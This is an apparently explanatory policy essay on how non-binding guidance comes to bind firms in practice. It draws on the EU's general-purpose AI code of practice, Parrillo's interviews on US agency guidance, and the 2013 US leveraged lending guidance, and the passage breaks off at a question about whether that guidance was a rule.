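# How voluntary guidance becomes binding in practice for frontier AI developers

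## What guidance is and how it can come to bind

Governments steer the developers of the most capable AI models (frontier developers) largely through documents that do not formally bind anyone. Public bodies publish guidelines on how they interpret a statute, panels of experts write codes of practice, and companies sign commitments about how they will test their models. Such non-binding norms are usually called soft law. Companies often come to follow soft law as if it were mandatory, whether or not its legal status changes. This process is called hardening.

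The European Union's code of practice for AI is a current example. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and extra duties on those that offer the most powerful of these, the models "with systemic risk". The code, published in July 2025, describes measures companies can take to meet these duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive, calls the code "a voluntary tool" on its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and says in a separate set of questions and answers that it "does not impose obligations". Even so, the web page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign on the ground that the code restricts innovation,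 as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews.

The code still affects companies that do not sign it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), such a company must report its own measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests comparing these measures with those in the code through a gap analysis, and warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. It acknowledges that the guidelines, like the code, do not bind companies, but says it will base its enforcement on them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies send the reports through the same official upload channel as the notices of serious incidents that the Act itself requires.

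In August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler (2026), in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from them that the Office expects a provider either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act requires providers to comply only with its own articles, not with the code's chapters. The quoted phrase is a paraphrase by a lawyer who represents providers, and the Office may have worded its expectation more carefully. If the paraphrase is accurate, the Office is already using the code to assess companies that declined to sign it.

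### The documents and who issues them

Guidance contrasts most clearly with what US lawyers call a legislative rule, a regulation with the force of law that a federal agency makes under power delegated by Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes the usual procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, and generally publishes the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. Opponents can then challenge the rule in court immediately. The nearest EU counterparts are delegated and implementing acts, through which the Commission fills in binding detail where a statute allows.

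Guidance is a document in which a public body explains how it reads the law or means to use its powers, without itself creating legal duties. US law distinguishes interpretive rules, which give the agency's reading of a statute or regulation, from policy statements, which announce how it plans to use its discretion. Lawyers agree that policy statements do not bind, but courts have been less consistent about interpretive rules. Guidance goes by many names, such as circulars, bulletins, memos and FAQs. Parrillo (2019), in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, cites estimates that a typical agency's guidance has twenty, forty or even two hundred times as many pages as its regulations. Agencies are supposed to apply guidance flexibly and give fair consideration to a firm's proposal for another way of meeting the law.

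A code of practice is more specific. It lists measures that companies can take, and companies sign up to it. Industry bodies write some codes alone. Independent experts drafted the code for the AI Act, and the AI Office and a board of member states judged whether it was adequate. The European Commission says its guidelines interpret the Act's obligations, while the code offers measures for meeting them.

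Technical standards bodies bring together experts, many of them from industry, to agree on how to design, test or document a product. The main ones in Europe are CEN and CENELEC. The EU can ask them for a harmonised standard, written to support a particular statute, but this can take years. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describes the GPAI code as a way to cover this delay, since the Act's duties were due to apply in August 2025. Prović works at the AI Office, so this is close to an inside account.

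Voluntary commitments come from the companies themselves. The most important kind in AI is the safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Most of what governments outside the United States and China have written about general-purpose AI is soft law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed texts from twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law. Definitions of general-purpose AI were concentrated in guidance and strategy papers.

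### Six routes to hardening

Guidance becomes binding most directly when a statute refers to it. For example, a city ordinance that requires builders to follow a trade association's electrical code makes that code law for every new house. Sometimes the statute binds only officials. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of the FDA Modernization Act, under which Food and Drug Administration staff may not deviate from the agency's guidance "without appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence". That clause gave drug companies no new duty, but it left the officials they deal with less free to accept other approaches.

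Following the document can also count as proof of compliance. A toy maker that builds to the published safety standard can point to that standard when inspected, while a maker that uses its own design has to show from scratch that the toy is safe. EU law gives harmonised standards a strong form of this effect, called a presumption of conformity, under which authorities treat anyone who follows the standard as compliant unless someone shows otherwise. A safe harbour is a related legal provision that protects those who follow a named document from some or all liability. The GPAI code offers less than either. Under its own terms, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

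A regulator may use a guidance document to choose whom to investigate. If a tax office publishes the normal range of expenses for restaurants and audits those outside it, every restaurant has a reason to stay within the range. The pressure is mostly informal enforcement, meaning questions, warnings, requests, delays and criticism that never become a formal decision. Even a firm that is right about the law can spend months of its lawyers' and engineers' time responding to the regulator.

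The pressure is greater when the body applying the document controls something the firm needs. A café owner waiting for a licence will follow the inspector's checklist on where to put the sink, because arguing would cost a month's trade. Agencies write guidance for these situations, such as manuals for staff who draft permits. Parrillo notes that high-stakes licensing schemes also discourage firms from challenging an agency's licensing policies in court, so judges rarely see the guidance that puts the most pressure on firms.

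Courts can also make guidance matter in practice. They may give weight to a public body's reading of the law, which lawyers call deference, or they may treat a document as evidence of what a careful person would have done. For example, ignoring the advisory parts of Britain's Highway Code is not in itself an offence, but after a crash it can count as evidence of negligence. US and EU judges differ in how much weight they give to guidance, and the US approach has changed in recent years.

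The last route needs no public authority, because buyers, insurers and investors demand that a firm follow the document. For example, a jeweller fits a certified alarm because the insurer will not write a policy without one. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner's forecast that international coordination on AI will come about this way, with voluntary commitments becoming shared assessments and market expectations "that function like regulation".

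### Legal status and practical effect

A statute that makes a guidance document compulsory changes what the law requires, and a court that adopts the document's reading of a statute can do the same. In the EU, the Commission may also approve a code of practice by implementing act, which gives the code "general validity within the Union" without changing its text. The other routes usually don't change a document's legal status, but some have lesser legal effects. A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, and the Commission may lower a company's fine in light of its commitments under the GPAI code.

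Guidance has practical binding effect when departing from it is lawful but too burdensome or risky for firms to attempt. Suppose a developer has an unusual way of testing its models that satisfies the AI Act better than anything in the code. The developer would lose in court if the code were law, but because it isn't, the developer ought to win. Winning might take a year of requests for information, though, with a product launch on hold and customers asking why the developer is in dispute with the regulator. Few firms would accept that in order to do things differently. A policy paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses the same distinction to accuse agencies of issuing documents without "legally binding effect" that nonetheless have "practical binding effect."

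Guidance can bind in practice even if no official intends it to, although US lawyers have argued for decades about officials' motives. The law professor Robert Anthony contended in 1992 that agencies often deliberately used guidance to coerce firms while pretending it did not bind. Parrillo, after interviewing 135 officials, company lawyers and others, agreed that firms were under pressure but attributed most of it to how Congress had designed the regulatory schemes rather than to any intent to coerce. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, reached a similar view. Its 2017 recommendation describes people who find "no practical escape" from a policy statement, and calls a focus on intent "often inadequate" for understanding why.

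It is hard to tell whether guidance binds in practice, because a firm that follows it may simply agree with it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the GPAI code. But Prović points out that the safety framework in the code resembles policies OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, and for companies in that position signing may have required little change. Meta's refusal also shows that a large company could decline. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of pressure. Better evidence is what happens to a firm that departs from the guidance, and whether firms adopt measures they had previously resisted.

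The language that lawyers and officials use about a document is another clue, though a modest one. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says in its summary that one measure of the voluntary code "requires providers" to define and allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk. The report interprets that measure by its literal wording, context and purpose, the standard methods for reading a statute. "Requires" may be shorthand for what signatories have promised, but people seldom read a text this closely unless they expect its exact wording to matter to someone with power over them.

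### What guidance offers and what it avoids

An agency can issue or withdraw guidance more quickly than a legislative rule, with fewer staff and less public involvement. Before committing money, firms can use guidance to learn how officials read a vague statute, which many of them badly want to know. "I cannot imagine a world without guidance," a former senior official of the Food and Drug Administration told Parrillo.

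Agencies can issue guidance quickly because they can skip steps that protect the people it affects. They need not invite public comments, although some do; the Commission took comments on its AI guidelines for a month. US courts have also sometimes refused to review a policy statement until the agency applies it to someone. This is a bigger problem when firms treat guidance as binding, because if they all comply, the agency may never need to bring a case that would let a judge rule on it. Critics conclude that agencies can use guidance to make what are effectively regulations. Others think this worry is overstated, and the Congressional Research Service mentions empirical research finding that agencies do not use guidance to escape scrutiny.

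American presidents have gone back and forth on this trade-off. George W. Bush ordered central review of significant guidance in 2007, and Barack Obama revoked the order. In 2019 Donald Trump went further, requiring notice and comment for significant guidance in most cases. Joe Biden revoked that requirement in 2021, and the Department of Labor then dropped its own version of the rules, which it said "unduly restricts the Department's ability to provide timely guidance". Most proposed remedies have the same problem, because each safeguard borrowed from rule-making also brings some of its delay.

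### Two senses of ossification

Ossification happens when a rule-maker can no longer revise its rules or guidance in reasonable time. In US administrative law, the word first referred to binding rules. Procedure, analysis and the threat of lawsuits can slow the making of a legislative rule so much that an agency gives up, or keeps an old rule long after the facts have changed. Guidance is then the obvious alternative. Similarly, the GPAI code came about because standards bodies were too slow for the Act's timetable.

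In the second sense, the guidance itself becomes hard to change. An agency may formally be able to rewrite a document in a week but find it too difficult in practice because so much depends on it. Firms have built procedures and hired staff around the old text and ask for consistency, and inspectors are familiar with it. If a statute cites the document by date, the legislature has to act as well, and if insurers have copied it into their contracts, the agency has no say over when they update them. Hardening by any of the six routes can add to this difficulty, and the issuing body does not control some of those routes.

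Rigidity in applying guidance is a related but separate problem. Parrillo found officials who would not let individual firms depart from a document, partly because of organisational habits that the officials had not intended and could not change without expensive reforms. Their agency might still replace the document every year. Another agency may leave a dated text untouched while its staff quietly grant exceptions. Outsiders can then learn less and less from the published version about what the agency expects.

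## Why regulated firms follow guidance that does not bind them: US federal agencies

The most detailed evidence on why firms obey guidance comes from Parrillo's study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, published as a report in 2017 and as an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation in 2019. Parrillo asked the people who write, apply and receive guidance what they do with it. Earlier legal scholars had relied mostly on court cases, but very little guidance reaches a court. When it does, judges mainly look for mandatory wording, such as "shall" instead of "may", and several agencies have learned to avoid such wording.

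The 135 interviews took place between September 2016 and July 2017. Most lasted 60 to 90 minutes and had no fixed list of questions. Parrillo first asked well-connected members and contacts of the Administrative Conference who knew guidance from experience, then interviewed those people and asked them for more names. About a quarter of the interviewees worked for agencies at the time, all as career officials. Another 48 percent worked in industry and 19 percent in NGOs and unions. Of the 100 people outside government, 58 had once been agency officials, including 10 Democratic and 13 Republican political appointees. Nearly half of the interviewees were experts on either the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The others knew workplace safety, energy, agriculture, aviation, banking or other health programmes.

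Interviewing suits a subject on which agencies keep few records, but it can't show how common anything is, including how often firms ask to depart from guidance or how often agencies agree. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, contrasts the article's in-depth interviewing with surveys analysed statistically. Parrillo's interviewees were not a random sample, and people in a Washington network are more likely to recommend a drug company's general counsel than the owner of a roofing firm. Officials may describe their own motives favourably, which matters for the dispute over whether agencies coerce firms on purpose. Parrillo partly makes up for these limits by comparing agencies with one another and by citing statistical studies where they exist.

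### Needing the agency's approval

Firms feel the most pressure to follow guidance when they need the agency's approval to act. According to Parrillo, the pressure grows with the value of the approval, the firm's uncertainty about getting it, the cost of applying again after a refusal, and the agency's freedom to delay.

New drugs rank high on all of these. A company may not sell a drug until the FDA accepts that it is safe and effective, and the studies needed to show this can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that wants to design its study differently from the way FDA guidance suggests can ask the agency beforehand, but a former official said the FDA often replies that the company may go ahead and that the design "will be a review issue". This means reviewers will decide whether the design was acceptable after the company has paid for the study. Few companies take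 that risk. A trade association official said that on these approvals they almost always follow even draft guidance, which the FDA is still taking comments on and may change.

Industry interviewees have some reason to exaggerate the pressure they are under. But staff at Public Citizen, a watchdog group that monitors the FDA, also said the agency has much more leverage before approval than after. An EPA official described the same change with pesticides. Before the EPA registers a product, the manufacturer runs whatever tests the guidance suggests. Afterward, the agency can cancel the registration only through a lengthy proceeding, so the manufacturer can comfortably say no.

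Delaying an approval can matter as much to a firm as refusing it. Carmakers need an EPA certificate on exhaust emissions before they ship a new model. A former senior EPA official said that a company could sue over a five-year delay but not over a delay of one or two years, which is still long enough for a competitor to get ahead. Pulp and paper mills also need EPA permits, which they must renew every five years. But their old permits stay in force while the agency considers the renewal, so the mills are freer to argue with the agency.

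### Keeping on good terms

Many firms deal with the same agency for decades, under rules so complicated that they will inevitably break some by accident. Following guidance helps them earn officials' trust, which they want so that officials will treat these lapses as honest mistakes. This is especially true of banks, which agencies examine regularly.

Adam Kushner, who directed civil enforcement at the EPA until 2012, told Parrillo about executives who phoned the enforcement office when they had no case pending. One chief executive arranged a meeting just to describe what the company was doing. A 1995 EPA policy explicitly offers lower penalties to companies that set up internal audits and report the violations they find, although the policy does not formally bind the agency. Parrillo cites a statistical study of 1993 to 2003, which found that firms that reported their own Clean Air Act violations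 also had fewer inspections afterwards, controlling for other factors. Another study, of pollution permits in six states, found that companies with better enforcement records got their permits faster.

An agency that approves a firm's products can also have leverage over matters that need no approval. The FDA used guidance to persuade antibiotic makers to revise their claims about promoting growth in animals. An official at a public interest group thought the companies complied partly because they expected a binding rule eventually, and partly because they would need the FDA's approval for other products.

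Some insiders considered these fears overblown. A former senior federal official said that the FDA reviewers who assess a drug don't know when its maker is in a dispute with the agency's enforcement staff. The general counsel of GlaxoSmithKline thought deliberate retaliation was rarer than companies believed, but expected that an official whom a company had overruled might be less forgiving next time. The companies' belief may be enough to make guidance binding in practice, because a firm may give up a lawful plan to avoid annoying an official who would not have minded.

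### The cost of a case

Some agencies act only after a firm has done something they consider unlawful. A firm regulated by such an agency has to weigh the chance that the agency will notice its conduct, the cost of defending itself, the chance of losing and the size of the penalty.

The pressure to follow guidance can be severe in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. The health department's inspector general can exclude hospitals, doctors and suppliers from federal health programmes, and excludes some three or four thousand people and firms a year. Some hospitals have closed soon after being excluded, including Chicago's 215-bed Edgewater Medical Center in 2001. The law allows exclusion for any false claim, however small, but the office uses the power far more narrowly and has rarely used it against hospitals. Still, a hospital that disagrees with the guidance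 on how to bill for a treatment would have to risk closing to test its view, so it will usually settle. Parrillo notes that, with so many settlements, the inspector general's practice shapes Medicare law to a large degree without any court ruling.

Fines alone often matter little to large firms, but fighting a case hurts a firm even if it wins. Kushner said that a refinery fighting the EPA would lose the attention of its top environmental and safety manager for as long as the case lasted. Bad publicity can hurt too, depending on who the alleged victims are. In studies of share prices, companies accused of cheating investors or harming customers lose much more value than the eventual penalties would explain, about seven times as much in accounting fraud cases. Companies accused of pollution generally lose only about as much as they later pay.

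Scores of interviewees discussed why firms follow guidance, but only four mentioned that a judge might defer to it. That is surprisingly few, given that lawyers had been debating judicial deference intensely for years. Parrillo's explanation is that most firms give in long before a judge's opinion could matter.

### The firm's own staff

Regulatory affairs staff, rather than lawyers or senior executives, often decide whether a company follows guidance. In drug companies, regulatory affairs departments grew after 1962, when Congress gave the FDA the power to judge whether drugs work. Their staff usually have backgrounds in science or engineering, and their job is to maintain the company's relations with the agency. Coleen Klasmeier, a former FDA lawyer who headed a law firm's FDA practice, told Parrillo that these staff regard guidance as law and disagreement with the agency as failure. The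 chief regulatory officer of Becton Dickinson, which makes medical devices, sometimes asked to depart from guidance, but had brought lawyers to only a handful of FDA meetings in 25 years. Many companies may therefore follow guidance without anyone asking whether the law permits another approach.

Compliance officers have a similar effect in healthcare and finance. Companies hired many more of them after 1991, when federal sentencing guidelines began to encourage compliance programmes. A healthcare lawyer who lectured to a group of them found them taken aback by the idea of questioning whether the Medicare agency had followed the right procedure. Small medical practices can't afford such staff, but many pay specialist billing companies, which learn the guidance and follow it. Parrillo is more cautious about compliance officers than about the other incentives, because companies publish little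 about how much authority these officers have.

### Where firms ignore guidance

If these incentives explain why firms comply, firms without them should comply less. Interviewees described several areas where firms lack them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), for example, approves nothing in advance and has so few inspectors that an average employer can expect a visit about once a century. Its fines are often only $3,000 to $5,000, and few companies with under 500 employees have a full-time safety specialist. John Newquist, who worked at OSHA for 29 years, said that the average construction company or manufacturer follows the agency's guidance "not at all". Large firms pay more attention, though some think they know more about safety than OSHA does. A separate agency inspects each mine four times a year, and a former employee of both agencies said that mine operators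 regard receiving guidance as part of normal business.

The Federal Trade Commission had a similar problem with companies that ran debt-settlement scams. It filed about 25 lawsuits and had to prove separately in each one that the company had broken the law, while many other scams continued. The scams stopped after the commission issued a binding rule that made cases quick to win.

Under the Clean Water Act, the EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers share guidance on which land counts as "waters of the United States". Landowners can ask the Corps whether they need a permit before they build, and the EPA can take them to court if they build without asking. An environmental lawyer told Parrillo that guidance works almost as well as a regulation for landowners who ask, but much less well against those who don't, because the EPA has to prepare each case from scratch. This is one lawyer's account,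 but it fits the wider pattern. The same guidance can have great force for one landowner and little for another, so its force can't come only from its wording or from what the agencies intended.

### Why officials refuse exceptions

A firm under these pressures could still ask the agency for an exception, but officials often refuse, even when they do not want to make the guidance binding.

Agencies apply guidance rigidly partly because companies object when others are treated differently. EPA settlements are public, so firms can see what their competitors agreed to, and they are less willing to report their own violations if they think a competitor got a better deal. Kushner used to tell companies that they might find the penalty policy arbitrary, but that it was equally arbitrary for everyone. Firms also spend money on the assumption that guidance will not change. Klasmeier said it was "far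 more common" for drug companies to complain that an FDA reviewer had ignored guidance than that a reviewer had followed it too closely. Much of the demand for rigid treatment comes from the firms themselves, which complicates the view of guidance as coercion.

Officials are also reluctant to make exceptions, partly because they fear criticism. At the EPA, a political appointee usually has to approve an exception, and members of Congress or journalists may present it as a favour to a company. A former senior official said that staff sometimes tell a firm it is right but that they can do nothing for it. OSHA officials worry that they will be blamed if they approve an unusual safety measure and someone gets hurt. Medicare officials expect that after each exception, other hospitals will ask for the same thing.

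Considering a request to depart from guidance also takes time. The Federal Aviation Administration publishes circulars that describe one acceptable way to meet a regulation. An airline that prefers another way has to redo the research behind the circular, so in practice the agency's way tends to become the only one. The FDA office for generic drugs handles roughly ten times as many applications as the office for new drugs, and a former FDA lawyer thought the generic drug office relied too much on checklists.

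Agency staff can keep using a form after the policy behind it changes. The Army Corps of Engineers decides around 45,000 times a year whether a piece of land falls under the Clean Water Act, and its field staff used a form based on guidance from the Bush administration. When the Obama administration published new draft guidance, staff kept using the old form, according to an official at an environmental group. An agency that wants to change its policy quickly may therefore have to change its forms and retrain its staff, as well as rewrite the guidance. At the FDA, by contrast, companies often start following a draft as soon as they see it.

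Firms can appeal to an official's superior but rarely want to, because they may meet the same official again on their next application. A former senior FDA official used to ask audiences to report unfair treatment and received only a couple of complaints a year. Superiors also have reason to back their staff, because they need to keep them. Many front-line officials are scientists who see little difference between guidance and regulation, and the head of the FDA's drug centre said managers were "always having to correct" them.

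Some officials refuse exceptions simply because they believe the policy is right and don't want to reconsider it. Parrillo finds this cause of rigidity harder to excuse, and thinks an agency that has made up its mind to this extent should go through the procedure for a binding regulation.

Agencies may also have a good reason to make guidance bind their own staff, because without instructions thousands of inspectors would each apply a statute in their own way. As Parrillo explains, an agency may lawfully order its front-line staff to follow a document, provided that firms can reach a more senior official with the power to approve a different approach. Firms then remain legally free to depart from the document. But if the senior official has no time or firms are afraid to ask, the internal order has much the same effect on a firm as a regulation. Interviewees described both problems.

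### The charge of evasion

Critics of guidance often suspect that agencies want firms to treat it as binding. Anthony, whose 1992 article was still the most cited work on the subject when Parrillo wrote, thought that disclaimers helped agencies in court while firms complied anyway. He accepted that some agencies might include disclaimers out of habit and in good faith, but suspected that many thought judges were easy to fool. Later critics used stronger language. Clyde Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, titled a 2017 inventory of guidance *Mapping Washington's Lawlessness* and called its contents "regulatory dark matter".

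Anthony's focus on motive influenced the Administrative Conference's 1992 recommendation. Anthony had objected to documents with the "intent or effect" of binding the public, but the recommendation condemned only those that agencies intended to be binding, according to *Understanding and Addressing Controversies About Agency Guidance* (The Regulatory Review, 2018). The Conference moved away from this intent test in 2017.

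Parrillo objects to the test because senior officials surely know that companies will comply. If that knowledge counted as an improper intention, many agencies, perhaps most, could never issue guidance.

Some of Parrillo's own interviews support the critics, though. After the FDA issued a regulation on drug labels in 2006, it quickly published about twenty guidance documents that everyone knew companies would have to follow. Klasmeier said many people saw these as a way for career staff to get around the version of the regulation the White House budget office had approved. A former general counsel of another agency described staff who tried to get superiors to sign guidance to commit them to a policy.

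Even an official with no intent to deceive may choose guidance over a regulation because it takes fewer resources and will change firms' behaviour almost as much. Parrillo acknowledges this concern but replies that it is about which policies are important enough to need full rule-making, and that courts stopped trying to draw that line decades ago. The reply is fair as a matter of law, but it doesn't show that officials seldom make this choice. Interviews are a poor way to find out, since few people would volunteer that they had avoided a legal safeguard. Parrillo's evidence is much stronger on why firms comply than on why agencies choose guidance.

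### Attempts to keep guidance flexible

Parrillo's preferred remedy is for agencies to allow exceptions, publish the reasons for each one and apply the same reasoning to every later case like it. A firm that won an exception would then change the policy for its competitors too, which answers the complaint about favouritism. The Administrative Conference adopted this idea in Recommendation 2017-5. Parrillo (2018) described the recommendation's other measures to a House committee in *Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*. Under these measures, agencies should train front-line staff to welcome requests for exceptions, give the decisions to offices used to talking with outsiders, and send appeals to someone other than the direct superior of the official who refused. They should also let trade associations or ombudspersons make requests, so that firms can stay anonymous.

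The recommendation is advisory and following it costs money, so it tells agencies to concentrate on the documents that affect the public most and worry less about those useful mainly for consistency. The FDA's generic drugs office has set up a policy team that includes lawyers to stop reviewers from treating guidance as binding. But even a flexible agency hears mostly from firms. Patients or people living near a factory seldom know that an agency is considering an exception, so Parrillo suggests consulting them when the agency first writes the guidance.

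Presidents and attorneys general have tried to control how agencies use guidance. In 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions told the Justice Department not to use it "for the purpose of coercing" anyone outside the federal government. President Trump's Executive Order 13891 of October 2019 went beyond the comment requirement for significant documents by ordering agencies to list all their current guidance in a searchable online database, state that it did not bind the public, and let people petition for changes. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2021. That June, a report from the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2021) found that agencies had no uniform process for issuing guidance and no archive of past documents. Without an archive, outsiders struggle to tell how often an agency has changed its position.

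The policy changed again in 2025. Executive Order 14192, which Trump signed that January, requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and guidance documents count as regulations under the order. In February, Attorney General Pam Bondi restored the Justice Department's limits on guidance, which the Biden administration had withdrawn.

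These measures mostly affect how agencies write and issue guidance. A database would help a drug company find the FDA's latest document, but the company would still need the FDA's approval and so would still follow the document. Making guidance harder to issue may also backfire. According to the Parrillo testimony, the worst outcome for openness is an agency that stops explaining its policy and decides each case separately. One drug company executive preferred guidance to waiting "twenty years" for a regulation. An agency that must find ten documents to repeal before it can publish a new one has a reason to leave an outdated document in place rather than replace it.

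Frontier developers do not need a licence to release a model under the EU's AI Act, and US pre-release testing is by agreement, so they mostly lack drug companies' strongest incentive to follow guidance, which is the need for approval. But they are few and easy to watch, they expect to deal with the same officials for years, and they employ policy and compliance staff to manage those relationships. This makes them more like a drug company between approvals than a builder whom OSHA may never visit, though how much they fear enforcement will depend on how regulators use their powers.

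## US bank supervisors' guidance on leveraged loans and models

Data from US banking can show how much guidance changes what firms do, which Parrillo's interviews could not measure. Examiners review the largest shared loans every year, and economists have studied how lending changed after supervisors issued guidance on leveraged loans, a risky kind of loan. Two of the three agencies that wrote the guidance have since withdrawn it.

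Leveraged loans go to companies that already owe a lot relative to what they earn, often to pay for a buyout. A bank usually arranges the loan and sells most of it to investors. When investors stopped buying in the 2008 financial crisis, large dealers were left with roughly $350 billion in loans and commitments they could not sell, according to *Financial Institutions, Financial Markets, and Financial Stability*, a speech by the future Federal Reserve chair (Powell, 2015). Supervisors wanted to stop this from happening again.

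### Six times earnings

Three agencies supervise most US banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). In March 2013 they jointly issued the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*, which replaced a text from 2001. They had published a draft a year earlier and received 16 comment letters. The agencies said they were not adopting the guidance as a rule. But they called its contents "minimum expectations", gave banks a "compliance date" two months away, and warned that weak risk management could contribute to a finding of unsafe and unsound banking, which they can punish.

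The guidance became known for its statement that debt above six times a borrower's yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation "raises concerns for most industries". The agencies included this figure in a long list of things a bank should consider when it writes its own lending standards, and they did not forbid loans above it.

The draft also included a test of whether the borrower could repay half its debt within five to seven years. Some commenters objected that this was a "bright line". The agencies replied that they had meant it as a general guide, and moved it to another part of the text as an example of what supervisors commonly accept as evidence that a borrower can repay. Twenty months later, they described the test as one of the guidance's expectations and counted how many loans failed it.

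### How examiners applied it

At first the guidance seemed to have little effect. In the 2013 review of large shared loans, examiners criticised 42 percent of a $429 billion sample of leveraged loans, meaning they found a weakness that might lead to a loss. Treasury & Risk's *Banks Resist Standards for Junk Loans* (2014) took this as a sign that banks had ignored the guidance. That is probably too harsh. The annual review looks at banks between the end of December and March, so most of these loans would have predated the guidance.

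From September 2013 the agencies then sent individual banks letters headed "Matters Requiring Attention", in which examiners tell a bank's management to fix a problem. Law360's *Bank Regulators Eyeing Leveraged Lending* (2014) reported that at least one OCC official had publicly mentioned enforcement orders and lower supervisory ratings. A bank with a lower rating can have trouble getting approvals it needs for other business. In 2014 the agencies also began monthly monitoring, according to the news report *Wall Street faces toughest regulatory challenge yet on new loan review*.

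But lending terms kept getting looser. In May 2014 a senior Federal Reserve supervisor warned of stronger action, according to Buyouts' *Fed warns of more action on leveraged loans*. Sources told reporters that until then the OCC had pressed banks harder than the Federal Reserve had under the same guidance. That summer the Federal Reserve sent Credit Suisse a sterner letter, headed "Matters Requiring Immediate Attention", though news reports disagree on whether it went out in July or September. The head of loan syndication at one US bank said that "banks will not go up against the regulators", and bankers told Buyouts that every bank in the market was now holding back on the most indebted deals.

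The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC published the results of their next review in November 2014, in the *Shared National Credits Program 2014 Leveraged Loan Supplement*. Examiners looked at leveraged loans to 782 borrowers, worth $623 billion. They criticised 33.2 percent of leveraged lending, compared with 3.3 percent of other large shared loans. They also criticised 54 percent of loans made since June 2013 to borrowers with debt above six times EBITDA. Using borrowers' own projections, they calculated that 77 percent of borrowers since June 2013 would repay half their debt within seven years, compared with 83 percent of earlier borrowers.

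The agencies wrote in the supplement that banks needed to "strengthen compliance with the guidance" and that examiners had noted "numerous exceptions" at all the large banks arranging these loans. They announced more frequent reviews and said that banks unwilling or unable to manage the risks properly "should cease their participation" in the business until they improved. Regulators normally write this way about binding rules. Examiners still used some judgement, since they did not criticize 46 percent of the newer loans above six times earnings. A bank could lawfully make such a loan, but it had to expect a roughly even chance that examiners would criticize it.

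On the same day, the agencies released frequently asked questions on how to define a leveraged loan and what supervisors expected when a bank made a loan that examiners would not pass (Federal Reserve, 2014). American Banker's *Regulators Tighten the Screws on Leveraged Lending* reported that officials told reporters some banks that had not fully complied had run out of time.

### How lending responded

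*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018), by three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studies the guidance's effect on the loan market. It compares large, closely supervised banks with other lenders before and after the guidance, and again after the November 2014 clarification. The guidance mainly affected the large banks, and only after the clarification, so for about twenty months the published text alone had not measurably achieved what supervisors wanted.

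The agencies' clarification came out on the same day as their promise of more frequent reviews, and within months of the letter to Credit Suisse, so it is hard to tell which of these made banks cut back. Banks may have finally understood what the agencies meant, or finally believed that examiners would act on it. The bankers' remarks from that summer suggest this belief played a large part. As far as is known, examiners made the guidance binding in practice through letters, meetings, loan ratings and extra reviews, without a fine, a formal order or any other sanction that a bank could contest in court.

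Kim and colleagues also found that leveraged lending moved to nonbanks, lenders that take no deposits and that bank examiners do not supervise. The agencies' first duty is to keep banks safe, so this may not seem like a failure. In the 2015 speech, Powell argued that such a move could make the financial system safer if the risk really left the large banks and went to investors with stable funding, or more fragile if it went to lenders that might face a run.

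The study's evidence on this is mixed. The nonbanks' lending policies were no laxer than the banks' had been. But the nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the loans they were now making. If so, banks had swapped a risk that examiners could see directly for one that examiners could see only through another firm's accounts. *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?*, a summary by Kim, Plosser and Santos for the New York Fed's blog, warns that policies aimed at risk across the whole banking system are more likely to have unintended consequences of this kind.

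Supervisors are still dealing with this problem. Bank lending to private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, has grown over the past decade, according to a Boston Fed report covered in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026). *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Federal Reserve was asking Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks how they value their private-credit loans and what collateral backs them. Private credit has grown for many reasons, and the 2013 guidance can explain only part of that growth.

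AI activity could similarly move to other developers if guidance constrains a few well-known ones while others offer customers nearly the same models. How much moves depends on how good the substitutes are. In corporate lending they were very good, because a company planning a buyout does not much care whether its lender is a bank.

### Was it a rule?

In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the guidance fell under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and lets Congress overturn the rule through a fast procedure. The three agencies had never sent the guidance to Congress. They argued that it was only a statement of policy, with no binding standards.

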